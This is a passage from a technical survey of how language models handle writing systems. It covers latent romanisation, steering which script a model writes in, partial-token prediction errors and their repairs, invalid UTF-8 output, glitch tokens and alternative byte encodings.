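In many of the misses, however, the sentence did not contain the concept named in the label. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels at least partly described the texts that activated the latent most, but the concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a latent labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on an English sentence about negotiations with prisoners, which does not mention preparedness, and inactive on the Cyrillic version. The label was arguably more accurate for the Cyrillic version than for the English. The miss rates therefore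 measure how consistently a latent responds across versions, and only partly how well its label predicts that response.

Karne suspects that latents are more reliable for forms of text that are common in training data. English accounts for 40 to 45% of pages in recent web crawls, Russian for 6 to 7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. The order of the miss rates fits this, but developers rarely publish how much Serbian Cyrillic their training data contains. When a latent misses, a more general or more specific one may have been active instead, as the latent for "short" was in the first-letter experiments, so a miss does not mean that the model failed to understand the sentence.

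### Romanised forms before the output

When a model writes in a non-Latin script, Latin fragments of the word sometimes appear inside the model first. Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *RomanLens*, call this latent romanisation. They studied it with the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's output vectors to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}(U h^{(\ell)})$$

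Here *U* contains the output vectors for all tokens, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is the prediction the model would make if its remaining layers did nothing.

When Llama-2-7B translated the French word for "door" into Hindi दरवाज़ा (*darwaza*), romanised fragments such as "w" and "aza" appeared between layers 20 and 29 of 32, before the Devanagari characters. To measure how often this happens, Saji and colleagues counted the generation steps at which a fragment of the romanised word had a probability above 0.1. They analysed the last ten layers of several models, including Gemma 2 9B, on five Indian languages, Chinese and Georgian. Romanised forms appeared at some steps but not all.

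Saji and colleagues also patched hidden states between translation prompts. Replacing the state for "sun" with one from a prompt about an elephant can make the model write the target language's word for "elephant". They report that models encode concepts similarly whether the source word is in its native script or romanised. Romanised answers typically appeared one or two layers earlier than answers in the native script.

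The logit lens can be unreliable at earlier layers because training adapts the output vectors to the final hidden state. A variant, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer, but Saji and colleagues avoided it because the correction might replace a romanised form with the final native-script answer.

The lens can also only show tokens that exist in the vocabulary. If a hidden state represents the sound *ka*, the closest available token may be the Latin fragment "ka", especially when the tokeniser splits Indian scripts into bytes. The Latin letters would then be partly a product of the measurement. Short fragments such as "w" could also reach a probability of 0.1 for other reasons. Like a probe, the lens cannot show that the model uses the information it reveals.

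In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when models converted words directly from one non-Latin script to another. As Llama-2-13B rewrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" (*kaduva*) in Devanagari, the fragments "ka", "adu" and "va" appeared in the upper half of its layers. Romanised forms were more frequent in this task than Saji and colleagues had found in translation. That makes sense, because this task, unlike translation, requires the model to preserve the word's sound.

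### Steering the output script

Gurgurov and colleagues then tried to control the script, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. From 900 sentence pairs in Hindi and in Arabic, each in native and Latin script, they computed the difference between the average hidden states at every layer and added it to the model's hidden states as it wrote:

$$v_\ell = \frac{\bar{h}_\ell^{\text{Latin}} - \bar{h}_\ell^{\text{native}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_\ell^{\text{Latin}} - \bar{h}_\ell^{\text{native}} \rVert}, \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

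A positive α pushes the output towards Latin letters, and a negative α pushes it towards the native script. At a strength of about 0.25, the output switched script in most cases in both directions, and almost always when the switch was from Latin to the native script. In one example, the model gave a sensible Hindi answer in Latin letters to a question about managing time written in Hindi in Devanagari.

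A direction averaged from Hindi and Arabic also turned most output in other scripts, including Cyrillic, Greek and Thai, into Latin. Reversing the direction sometimes shifted languages that normally use Latin letters towards different scripts, with Polish output moving towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai and French towards Arabic. The direction therefore seems to separate Latin from all other scripts without specifying which of them to use.

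A linear probe distinguished native from romanised text almost perfectly in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B but did little better than chance in the early ones. The two versions consist of different tokens from the start, so the early layers must carry information about script. The low score there probably comes from how the probe was trained.

### Attention heads that choose the script

To locate the choice of script, Gurgurov and colleagues patched single attention heads between runs on the native and romanised versions of a prompt. They measured how each patch changed the balance between tokens that begin with native letters and tokens that begin with Latin ones:

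$$m = \log \sum_{t \in \text{native}} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in \text{Latin}} e^{z_t}$$

Here $z_t$ is the score of token *t*. Patching from Devanagari runs into Latin runs revealed a few heads with large effects, all in layers 20 to 30 of 32. In the opposite direction, many heads had small effects and none stood out.

The researchers then patched the top five of 1,024 heads while the model answered 70 new prompts. The table shows how often the output changed script.

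| Patched steps | Latin to Devanagari | Devanagari to Latin |
|---|---|---|
| First generated token only | 36% | 4% |
| Every generated token | 100% | 77% |

In the first direction, patching five random heads never changed the script, and patching only two or three of the top heads usually didn't change it either. Setting the top ten heads to zero made the model switch from Devanagari to Latin in 20% of cases, but never from Latin to Devanagari.

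Gurgurov and colleagues infer that Latin is the model's default and that a small group of heads can override it. The vocabulary may partly explain this asymmetry. Llama 3 splits Devanagari into small pieces, so raising the scores of a fairly small set of tokens is enough to make the model start writing it. Latin text draws on tens of thousands of tokens, which many components may influence. The model also has other ways to choose a script, since 80% of cases stayed in Devanagari without the ten heads.

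The heads found with Hindi were largely the same as those found with Arabic, and they also changed the script of most of the other languages tested, which included Russian, Greek and Japanese. When asked in Cyrillic for a short poem, the patched model wrote Russian in Latin letters, including *kak zvezda v nochi* ("like a star in the night"). The researchers took the patched values for each language from prompts in that language, so the test did not show whether activations from one language would work in another. It used only ten questions per language.

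### When a feature belongs to a language

These experiments suggest several ways to check whether a neuron or latent represents Hindi. If removing diacritics or changing the spelling switches it off, it probably responds to particular tokens. If it is active on any Devanagari text, including Marathi, it responds to the script. A feature for Hindi should respond to many Hindi sentences in both scripts, and much less to other languages in either script. A feature that responds to the same topic in Hindi, English and Russian represents meaning.

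Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) alone cannot separate the effects of language and script, because the two change together for most of the languages it is used to test. Adding romanised text helps, but the researcher has to compare each neuron's activity on both versions directly. Selecting a new set of neurons for each script can make a neuron seem to disappear even if its activity hasn't changed.

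A feature's effect on output can also be misleading. If replacing a Hindi neuron's activation with its average on English text stops the model from writing Hindi, the neuron may represent the language itself or support writing in Devanagari. Similarly, a researcher who had tested the attention heads only on Arabic could have called them Arabic heads, but the same heads can switch Russian between Cyrillic and Latin.

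## When a boundary falls inside a word or a character

With some of its neurons switched off, Llama 3.2 1B changed script in the middle of a Hindi word but still more or less finished the word. Models also often continue ordinary prompts badly when they stop in the middle of a word. This is usually because the prompt ends partway through a token, so its last tokens form a sequence that rarely or never appeared in training.

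### A toy example

Suppose b follows the letter a 60% of the time and c follows it the other 40%. The vocabulary contains a, b, c and ab, and the tokeniser always joins a and b into ab. In the training data, the token a therefore comes only before c. Given a prompt that ends in the token a, a well-trained model predicts c with certainty.

The model does have the right frequencies, but they appear in its predictions one token earlier. If 10% of texts begin with the letter a, the model starts a text with the token ab 6% of the time and with the token a 4% of the time. To predict the letter after "a", remove the last token from the prompt, take all tokens that begin with a, and work out what share of their probability belongs to ab:

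$$\frac{0.06}{0.06 + 0.04} = 0.6$$

Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, analyse a similar case, in which the tokeniser merges every AA. After a prompt that ends in a single A, the model never outputs another A, however often one follows in the true distribution. They also trained a transformer on text from a more complicated random process. Its predictions had the same gaps, and the conversion accurately recovered the true probabilities.

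### From token to character probabilities

A trailing space in the prompt is enough to cause the problem in a real model. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-2 with the start of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The token " one" had a probability of 0.98. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 0.0000005, and GPT-2 continued with "ills of the world". A word's token normally includes the space before it, so a separate space token suggests that no common word follows.

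Token probabilities can also be inconsistent when read as probabilities of strings. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.2 1B on the words " natural language" in *Are you going to finish that?*. The model gave the continuation " processing" a probability of 0.788, but gave " processin" only 0.0000135. Every text that continues with " processing" also continues with " processin", so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. It is lower because it covers only texts in which the tokeniser split the word in an unusual place.

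The general solution is to add up all the token sequences that cover a string. A sequence covers the string *s* if its text begins with *s* and would stop short of the end of *s* without its last token. In the toy example, the sequences that cover "a" are a and ab. If *C(s)* is the set of covering sequences, the probability that a text begins with *s* is

$$P(s) = \sum_{(t_1,\dots,t_m) \in C(s)} \; \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

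and the probability that the next character is *x* is

$$P(x \mid s) = \frac{P(sx)}{P(s)}$$

The formula needs only the token probabilities that the model already computes, so it works without retraining. The difficulty is that the number of sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the string. With GPT-2's vocabulary, 36,608 sequences cover "Hello, worl".

### Exact and approximate remedies

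Most of those sequences add little to the total probability. For "Hello, worl", the one that ends in " world" accounts for 98% of it. Vieira and colleagues therefore use beam search, which builds the sequences from left to right and keeps only the *K* most probable groups at each step. Its running time grows linearly with the length of the text. On four models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the error changed little once *K* reached 8.

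Token healing, an older and simpler remedy, removes the last token of the prompt and requires the next token to begin with the removed text. This works for the proverb, because " one" begins with the removed space. It fails on "Hello, worl", which GPT-2's tokeniser cuts into Hello · , · ␣wor · l. After the l is removed, the most probable token that begins with l is l itself, so the model picks it again and writes "worlwide".

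Phan and colleagues reduce the search in another way, by treating any sequence that the tokeniser would never produce as impossible. Once the last token is fixed, the text before it has only one permitted tokenisation, so a program need only try each position where the last token could start. For "yummy", this finds yum · m · yum, the beginning of "yummyum". Token healing misses that sequence because it removes "my" and considers only tokens that begin with "my".

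Both methods are exact, but for slightly different distributions. Trained models give a little probability to token sequences that the tokeniser would never produce. Vieira and colleagues include this probability, while Phan and colleagues set it to zero. Including it gave text a noticeably higher probability than counting only the usual tokenisation. Some increase is inevitable, because the probabilities of other tokenisations are added to that of the usual one, but its size shows that the models give those other splits more than a negligible probability.

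Code completion is a practical test because a programmer's cursor can be anywhere. Phan and colleagues had CodeLlama 7B fill gaps in Python programs, using a prompt format in which the model continues directly from the code before the gap. It solved 45.0% of the problems when it always chose the most probable token. Two simple repairs, token healing and a related heuristic, raised this to about 63%, nearly as high as the 63.9% reached with the exact method.

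Predictions converted to bytes can also be averaged across models with different vocabularies. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, Yi 1.5 6B scored 63.4%, Mistral 7B 62.1% and their average 65.4%. The conversion made almost no difference to either model alone. Converting takes extra memory and time because the model has to produce several bytes for each token.

A program that only needs to continue a prompt can avoid most of that computation. It samples one covering sequence in proportion to its probability, and then the model generates ordinary tokens. The exact calculation is necessary only around the end of the prompt.

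### Natural prompts in Chinese, German and code

People writing prompts in English can mostly avoid the problem by ending the prompt after a complete word, without a space. Xu and colleagues tested text in which that rule does not help. Chinese has no spaces between words, and a token such as 是一个 ("is a") contains more than one word. German joins words into compounds, which tokenisers often split at points other than the boundaries between those words. *Eigelb* ("egg yolk") consists of *Ei* ("egg") and *gelb* ("yellow"), but one tokeniser splits it into E · igel · b. In Python, the characters `():` at the end of a function's first line can be a single token.

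The researchers used standard segmentation programs to find word boundaries in Chinese and German Wikipedia articles. For code, they counted the position after each punctuation mark as a boundary. The table shows the percentage of these boundaries that fall inside a token.

| Tokeniser | Chinese | German | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan | 24.9 | 37.2 | 66.3 |
| Llama 3 | 24.5 | 37.8 | 68.1 |
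| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.4 | 4.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3 | 20.0 | 6.5 | 68.1 |
| OLMo 2 | 14.9 | 8.1 | 68.1 |
| Gemma | 14.1 | 3.4 | 25.1 |

Adding more Chinese tokens to a vocabulary does not necessarily make the boundaries match better. Hunyuan's vocabulary has 45,131 Chinese tokens and Llama 3's has 4,301, yet their rates are almost the same.

To measure the effect on predictions, Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence or a piece of code and supplied the beginning of the answer. Repetition has only one right answer, so any other continuation is an error. They tested two versions of the supplied text, one ending at a word boundary inside a token and the other ending earlier, where that token begins. The last column compares the probability of the correct next token in the two versions, calculated from the average difference in log-probability, assuming the published values are natural logarithms.

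| Text | Model | Correct, cut inside a token (%) | Correct, cut between tokens (%) | Probability inside, relative to between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen3 32B | 15.4 | 93.9 | 1/1,800 |
| Chinese | Hunyuan 4B | 16.4 | 94.0 | 1/1,100 |
| German | Qwen3 32B | 16.4 | 89.5 | 1/740 |
| German | Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1 | 88.4 | 1/65 |
| Code | Qwen3 32B | 5.1 | 88.5 | 1/1,900 |
| Code | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2 | 99.2 | 1/930 |
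| Code | Gemma 3 4B | 4.0 | 99.6 | 1/10 |

According to the paper's summary, the probability falls by a factor of a thousand. That fits the Chinese results and most of the code results, but not all the German ones. Gemma's probability on code fell only tenfold, but that was enough to put another token ahead, so its top prediction was hardly ever right.

Some of the errors would do little harm outside a repetition test. After 它是 ("it is"), Qwen3 32B left out 一个 ("a") and wrote the word for "archipelago". Other models inserted a space, skipped a character or chose a phrase with the same meaning. When translating a sentence from English into Chinese, which allows more than one good answer, Qwen3 32B matched the expected continuation 16.0% of the time when the cut fell inside a token and 51.0% when it fell between tokens.

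These figures also describe only prompts that end inside a token. In a chat, a special marker separates the user's message from the reply, so the model does not have to complete the message's last token. The problem mainly affects code completion and other uses where the model continues a text directly.

### Model size and repairs

Larger models lost at least as much accuracy as smaller ones in the same family. Xu and colleagues suspect that larger models learn the tokeniser's patterns better. Given "natural language processin", Llama 3.2 1B assigns the final g a probability of 0.002. The prompt ends in the tokens ␣process · in, which the tokeniser would never produce for "processing". A model that has learned this more thoroughly should be even more confident that no g follows.

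Here the model has to produce an unusual split, which it learned not to do in training. This is consistent with the experiments in which Gemma 2 9B answered questions almost as well when every character was a separate token, because those tested whether a model can interpret unusual splits.

Token healing brought Qwen3 32B's accuracy to 99.1% in Chinese, 94.1% in code and 83.2% in German. German probably scored lower because of words such as *Eigelb*. If the prompt ends in " Ei", healing allows only tokens that begin with " Ei", which rules out the word's usual tokenisation because that starts with the shorter " E". ByteSampler, a method that considers every permitted tokenisation of the end of the prompt, reached 100% in all three and needed on average about one extra model run per prompt.

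Training could also reduce the problem. DeepSeek randomly split some tokens made of several punctuation marks while training DeepSeek-V3, but did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the splits. Random splits helped small models answer questions about letters in the StochasTok experiments, so they might help here too. However, they also increase the number of tokens in a text and spread each string's probability over more token sequences, which is why Xu and colleagues recommend fixing the problem when the model is used. Such fixes could become necessary in English as well if tokenisers merge across spaces, because a prompt that ends after a complete word could still end inside a token.

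### Output that is not text

When a boundary falls inside a character, the model can produce bytes that do not form text at all. The proof by Firestone and colleagues that any vocabulary with incomplete characters allows this is short. Let *V* be the vocabulary, *V\** the set of all finite token sequences, and *U\** the set of all valid UTF-8 strings. If a token *v* is not valid UTF-8, then

$$v \in V^{*} \quad \text{but} \quad v \notin U^{*}$$

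because a single token is already a sequence. A model that writes *v* and stops has produced invalid output.

*Beyond Perplexity* (Moon, Oba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rare Chinese character whose bytes are F0 AB 9D 80. A continuation byte must follow F0 AB. If the model writes F0 instead, it starts a second four-byte character before finishing the first, and no program can decode F0 AB F0 as text.

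The proof shows that invalid output is possible, not that it is common. Software can prevent it by blocking every token that would break UTF-8's rules, which are simple enough to check one byte at a time.

A program can garble valid output by decoding it too early. The fifth token of the *Rigveda* quotation ends with the first two bytes of न, so a program that decodes the first five tokens separately from the rest loses that character. Firestone and colleagues trace such bugs in four widely used programs that ran language models and displayed text as the model generated it. The usual fix is to hold back bytes until they complete a character.

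Programs that force a model's output to follow a grammar can fail when a token contains only part of a character. The mathematical symbol ∀, for example, may be split into two tokens, E2 88 and 80, neither of which is a character. SynCode, one such program, checked its rules character by character and crashed on all 100 examples of a test that asked for an emoji. After Firestone and colleagues rewrote the rules in terms of bytes, it never crashed and gave the expected emoji 62% of the time.

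### Learning to write valid characters

Moon and colleagues studied how long a model takes to learn the rules of UTF-8. They trained a 355-million-parameter model on 80 billion tokens, 10% English and 30% each of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Its vocabulary had only 8,000 items, so it had to write many characters as separate bytes. At 420 points during training, they gave it the first bytes of a character and examined what it wrote next.

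The paper's main score gives partial credit to a character that is unfinished but correct so far. When the prompt contained only a character's first two bytes, this score settled after 4.2 billion training tokens, while perplexity had settled after 2.1 billion. A developer who looked only at perplexity could therefore think the model had learned to write valid characters when it had not.

When a sentence preceded the unfinished character, the order was reversed, and validity settled before perplexity. The delay therefore applies to the unusual case of a text that begins with part of a rare character. It was also observed in a single training run of one small model.

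By the end of training, the partial-credit score was between 95% and 96% for characters that had occurred in training, whether common or rare, and 87% for characters that had not. The unseen characters all had four bytes, while the others had three, so Moon and colleagues ran a second test with unseen three-byte characters. The model did about as well on these as on familiar ones, which suggests that the number of bytes mattered more than the character's frequency.

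The model wrote the same emoji in all 43 cases where it was given only the byte F0, which starts a four-byte character. Moon and colleagues say this emoji was the only four-byte character in the training data, which is surprising for 80 billion tokens of web text. It is also unclear why they report 0% validity for this test, since the emoji's bytes, F0 9F 92 95, are valid UTF-8.

### Valid but wrong characters

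A valid character may still be the wrong one. When the sentence indicated which character should come next, the model completed the right one 60.3% of the time. Moon and colleagues found 51 errors in which the model gave the correct byte sequence a higher probability than the sequence it wrote. It made these errors because it always chose the most probable next byte. After the byte E3, for example, the wrong choice was always 80. UTF-8 permits all these bytes at that point, so a program that enforces valid UTF-8 would not have corrected them.

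Moon and colleagues then gave the same tests to ten open models. The scores below are averages over languages and numbers of supplied bytes.

| Model | Valid, with partial credit (%) | Fully decodable (%) | Right character, with context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues' 355M model | 93.5 | 39.8 | 47.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4 | 33.9 | 33.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.0 | 49.9 | 23.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5 | 28.0 | 14.3 |
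| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.8 | 49.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.7 | 89.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100 | 35.7 | 0.0 |

Most applications need text they can decode, so the second column is the relevant one for them. That measure may be too strict, because the researchers scored the output after a fixed number of steps. A model could lose the point just because the test stopped in the middle of a character.

Oddly, the newest models did worst in the last column. Moon and colleagues suggest that a small vocabulary gives a model more practice at writing characters byte by byte. The partial token problem could produce the same result. The researchers chose characters missing from their own model's 8,000-item vocabulary, but a much larger vocabulary probably contains many of them as single tokens. When a character is a single token, a prompt that stops after its first two bytes ends inside that token. As with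 the letter a in the toy example, the model has learned that these separate bytes do not lead to that character. Qwen3.5's 0.5% is therefore poor evidence of how often it writes the wrong character in ordinary use.

### Incomplete and under-trained tokens

A model learns about a token's spelling and meaning only from the training texts that contain it. Some tokens rarely appear in the training texts, often because the developers built the tokeniser from a different sample of text. Researchers call these under-trained tokens, or glitch tokens when they make a model behave erratically. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) attributes to skewed data.

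*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) traces several under-trained tokens in one published tokeniser to single documents. One long token of run-together Latin filler text comes from a document that repeats it to illustrate long variable names in Java. Another, "Ostschwizertütsch", comes from a list of Wordle solutions sorted by Swiss German dialect. The same tokeniser has no token for the byte F1 and replaces it with the end-of-text marker.

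*TokEval* (2026) reports that three English tokenisers also lack some of the 256 byte values, because the training program included only bytes that occurred in its sample. Byte-fallback vocabularies can instead contain tokens that the tokeniser never uses. Such a vocabulary has both an ordinary token "a" and a token for the byte 61, which is how UTF-8 stores the same letter. The tokeniser always uses the ordinary one, so the model gets no training on the byte token.

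One way to find under-trained tokens is to compare the vocabulary's embeddings with those of tokens known to be untrained. *MUTANT* (2025) describes adding dummy tokens to the vocabulary, averaging their embeddings after training and looking for the closest real tokens. In one model, the tokeniser for Indian languages filled the last 10% of its vocabulary with multi-word items. The method flagged far fewer tokens in this model than in a similar one with ordinary BPE.

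Which tokens cause trouble depends on more than the vocabulary. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the Llama 2 models, which use the same tokeniser, had only 1,070 glitch tokens in common, a similarity of about 34%. A list of glitch tokens for one model is therefore of limited use for another.

Tests of single tokens also tend to leave out incomplete tokens, which contain only some of a character's bytes. According to Firestone and colleagues, *Fishing for Magikarp* excluded them because its test prompts had to be valid text. Later work on "improbable bigrams" tested pairs of incomplete tokens instead. One token might end with the first two bytes of a character and the next begin with the third, so the pair is valid text even though neither token is valid alone. Firestone and colleagues report that such pairs allow attacks similar to those that use glitch tokens. A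 vocabulary may therefore pass a test of its complete tokens and still contain combinations that the model handles badly.

One possible repair is to replace a glitch token in the prompt with other tokens that spell the same string, as the title of *GlitchPatch* (2026) suggests. This is plausible because many models can combine a word's fragments even when the split is unfamiliar.

### Encodings other than UTF-8

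Developers could also change the bytes themselves. Jang and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on Korean, Chinese, Tamil or Georgian text, testing 38 combinations of language and encoding. The models read the encoded units directly, without merging them into longer tokens. The encodings ranged from one unit per character, through UTF-8's three bytes, to eight units of two bits each.

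The researchers trained all models for a given language once on the same text, which had about 6 billion characters. They measured how well each model predicted every distinct character, then averaged over characters so that rare ones counted as much as common ones. The table shows the correlation between the logarithm of the encoded text's length and the prediction error. A positive value means that longer encodings tended to have higher error.

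| Language | What one character usually represents | Correlation | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | A unit of meaning | 0.91 | below 0.001 |
| Korean | A syllable | 0.69 | 0.013 |
| Tamil | A consonant or vowel | −0.15 | 0.719 |
| Georgian | A consonant or vowel | −0.38 | 0.405 |

Shorter encodings helped in Chinese and Korean but made no clear difference in Tamil and Georgian, even when one encoding was seven or eight times as long as another. Because every model went through the text once, those with longer encodings trained for more steps. They still did worse in Chinese and Korean, so a lack of computation cannot explain their worse performance.

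Jang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information a character carries. Chinese and Korean need fewer than half as many characters as Tamil and Georgian to express the same content. Splitting a character that stands for a whole syllable or idea may force the model to reassemble useful information, while a character that stands for a single consonant carries little to reassemble. Because the comparison covers only four languages, other differences between them could also be responsible.

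The best Korean encoding wrote each syllable as three jamo, with a placeholder if there was no final consonant. It did better than the shorter encoding with one unit per syllable. UTF-8 is a close comparison because it also uses three units per syllable and, for Korean, the same number of distinct units, 68. The main difference is that jamo correspond to letters and UTF-8's bytes do not, so the advantage over UTF-8 probably comes from representing letters.

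That advantage disappeared when the encoding left out the placeholder, which made some syllables shorter than others. Encodings that split Chinese characters into their visible components also varied in length and did no better than their length would predict. Jang and colleagues infer that meaningful parts help only when every character has the same number of units. This conclusion is tentative because the fixed-length jamo encoding is the only positive example.

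It is unclear how far the results apply to larger models that use BPE, in which common characters and words are single tokens regardless of their bytes. The alternative encodings still carry a risk of invalid output, because a model can combine jamo or character components into something that is not a character. Jang and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.
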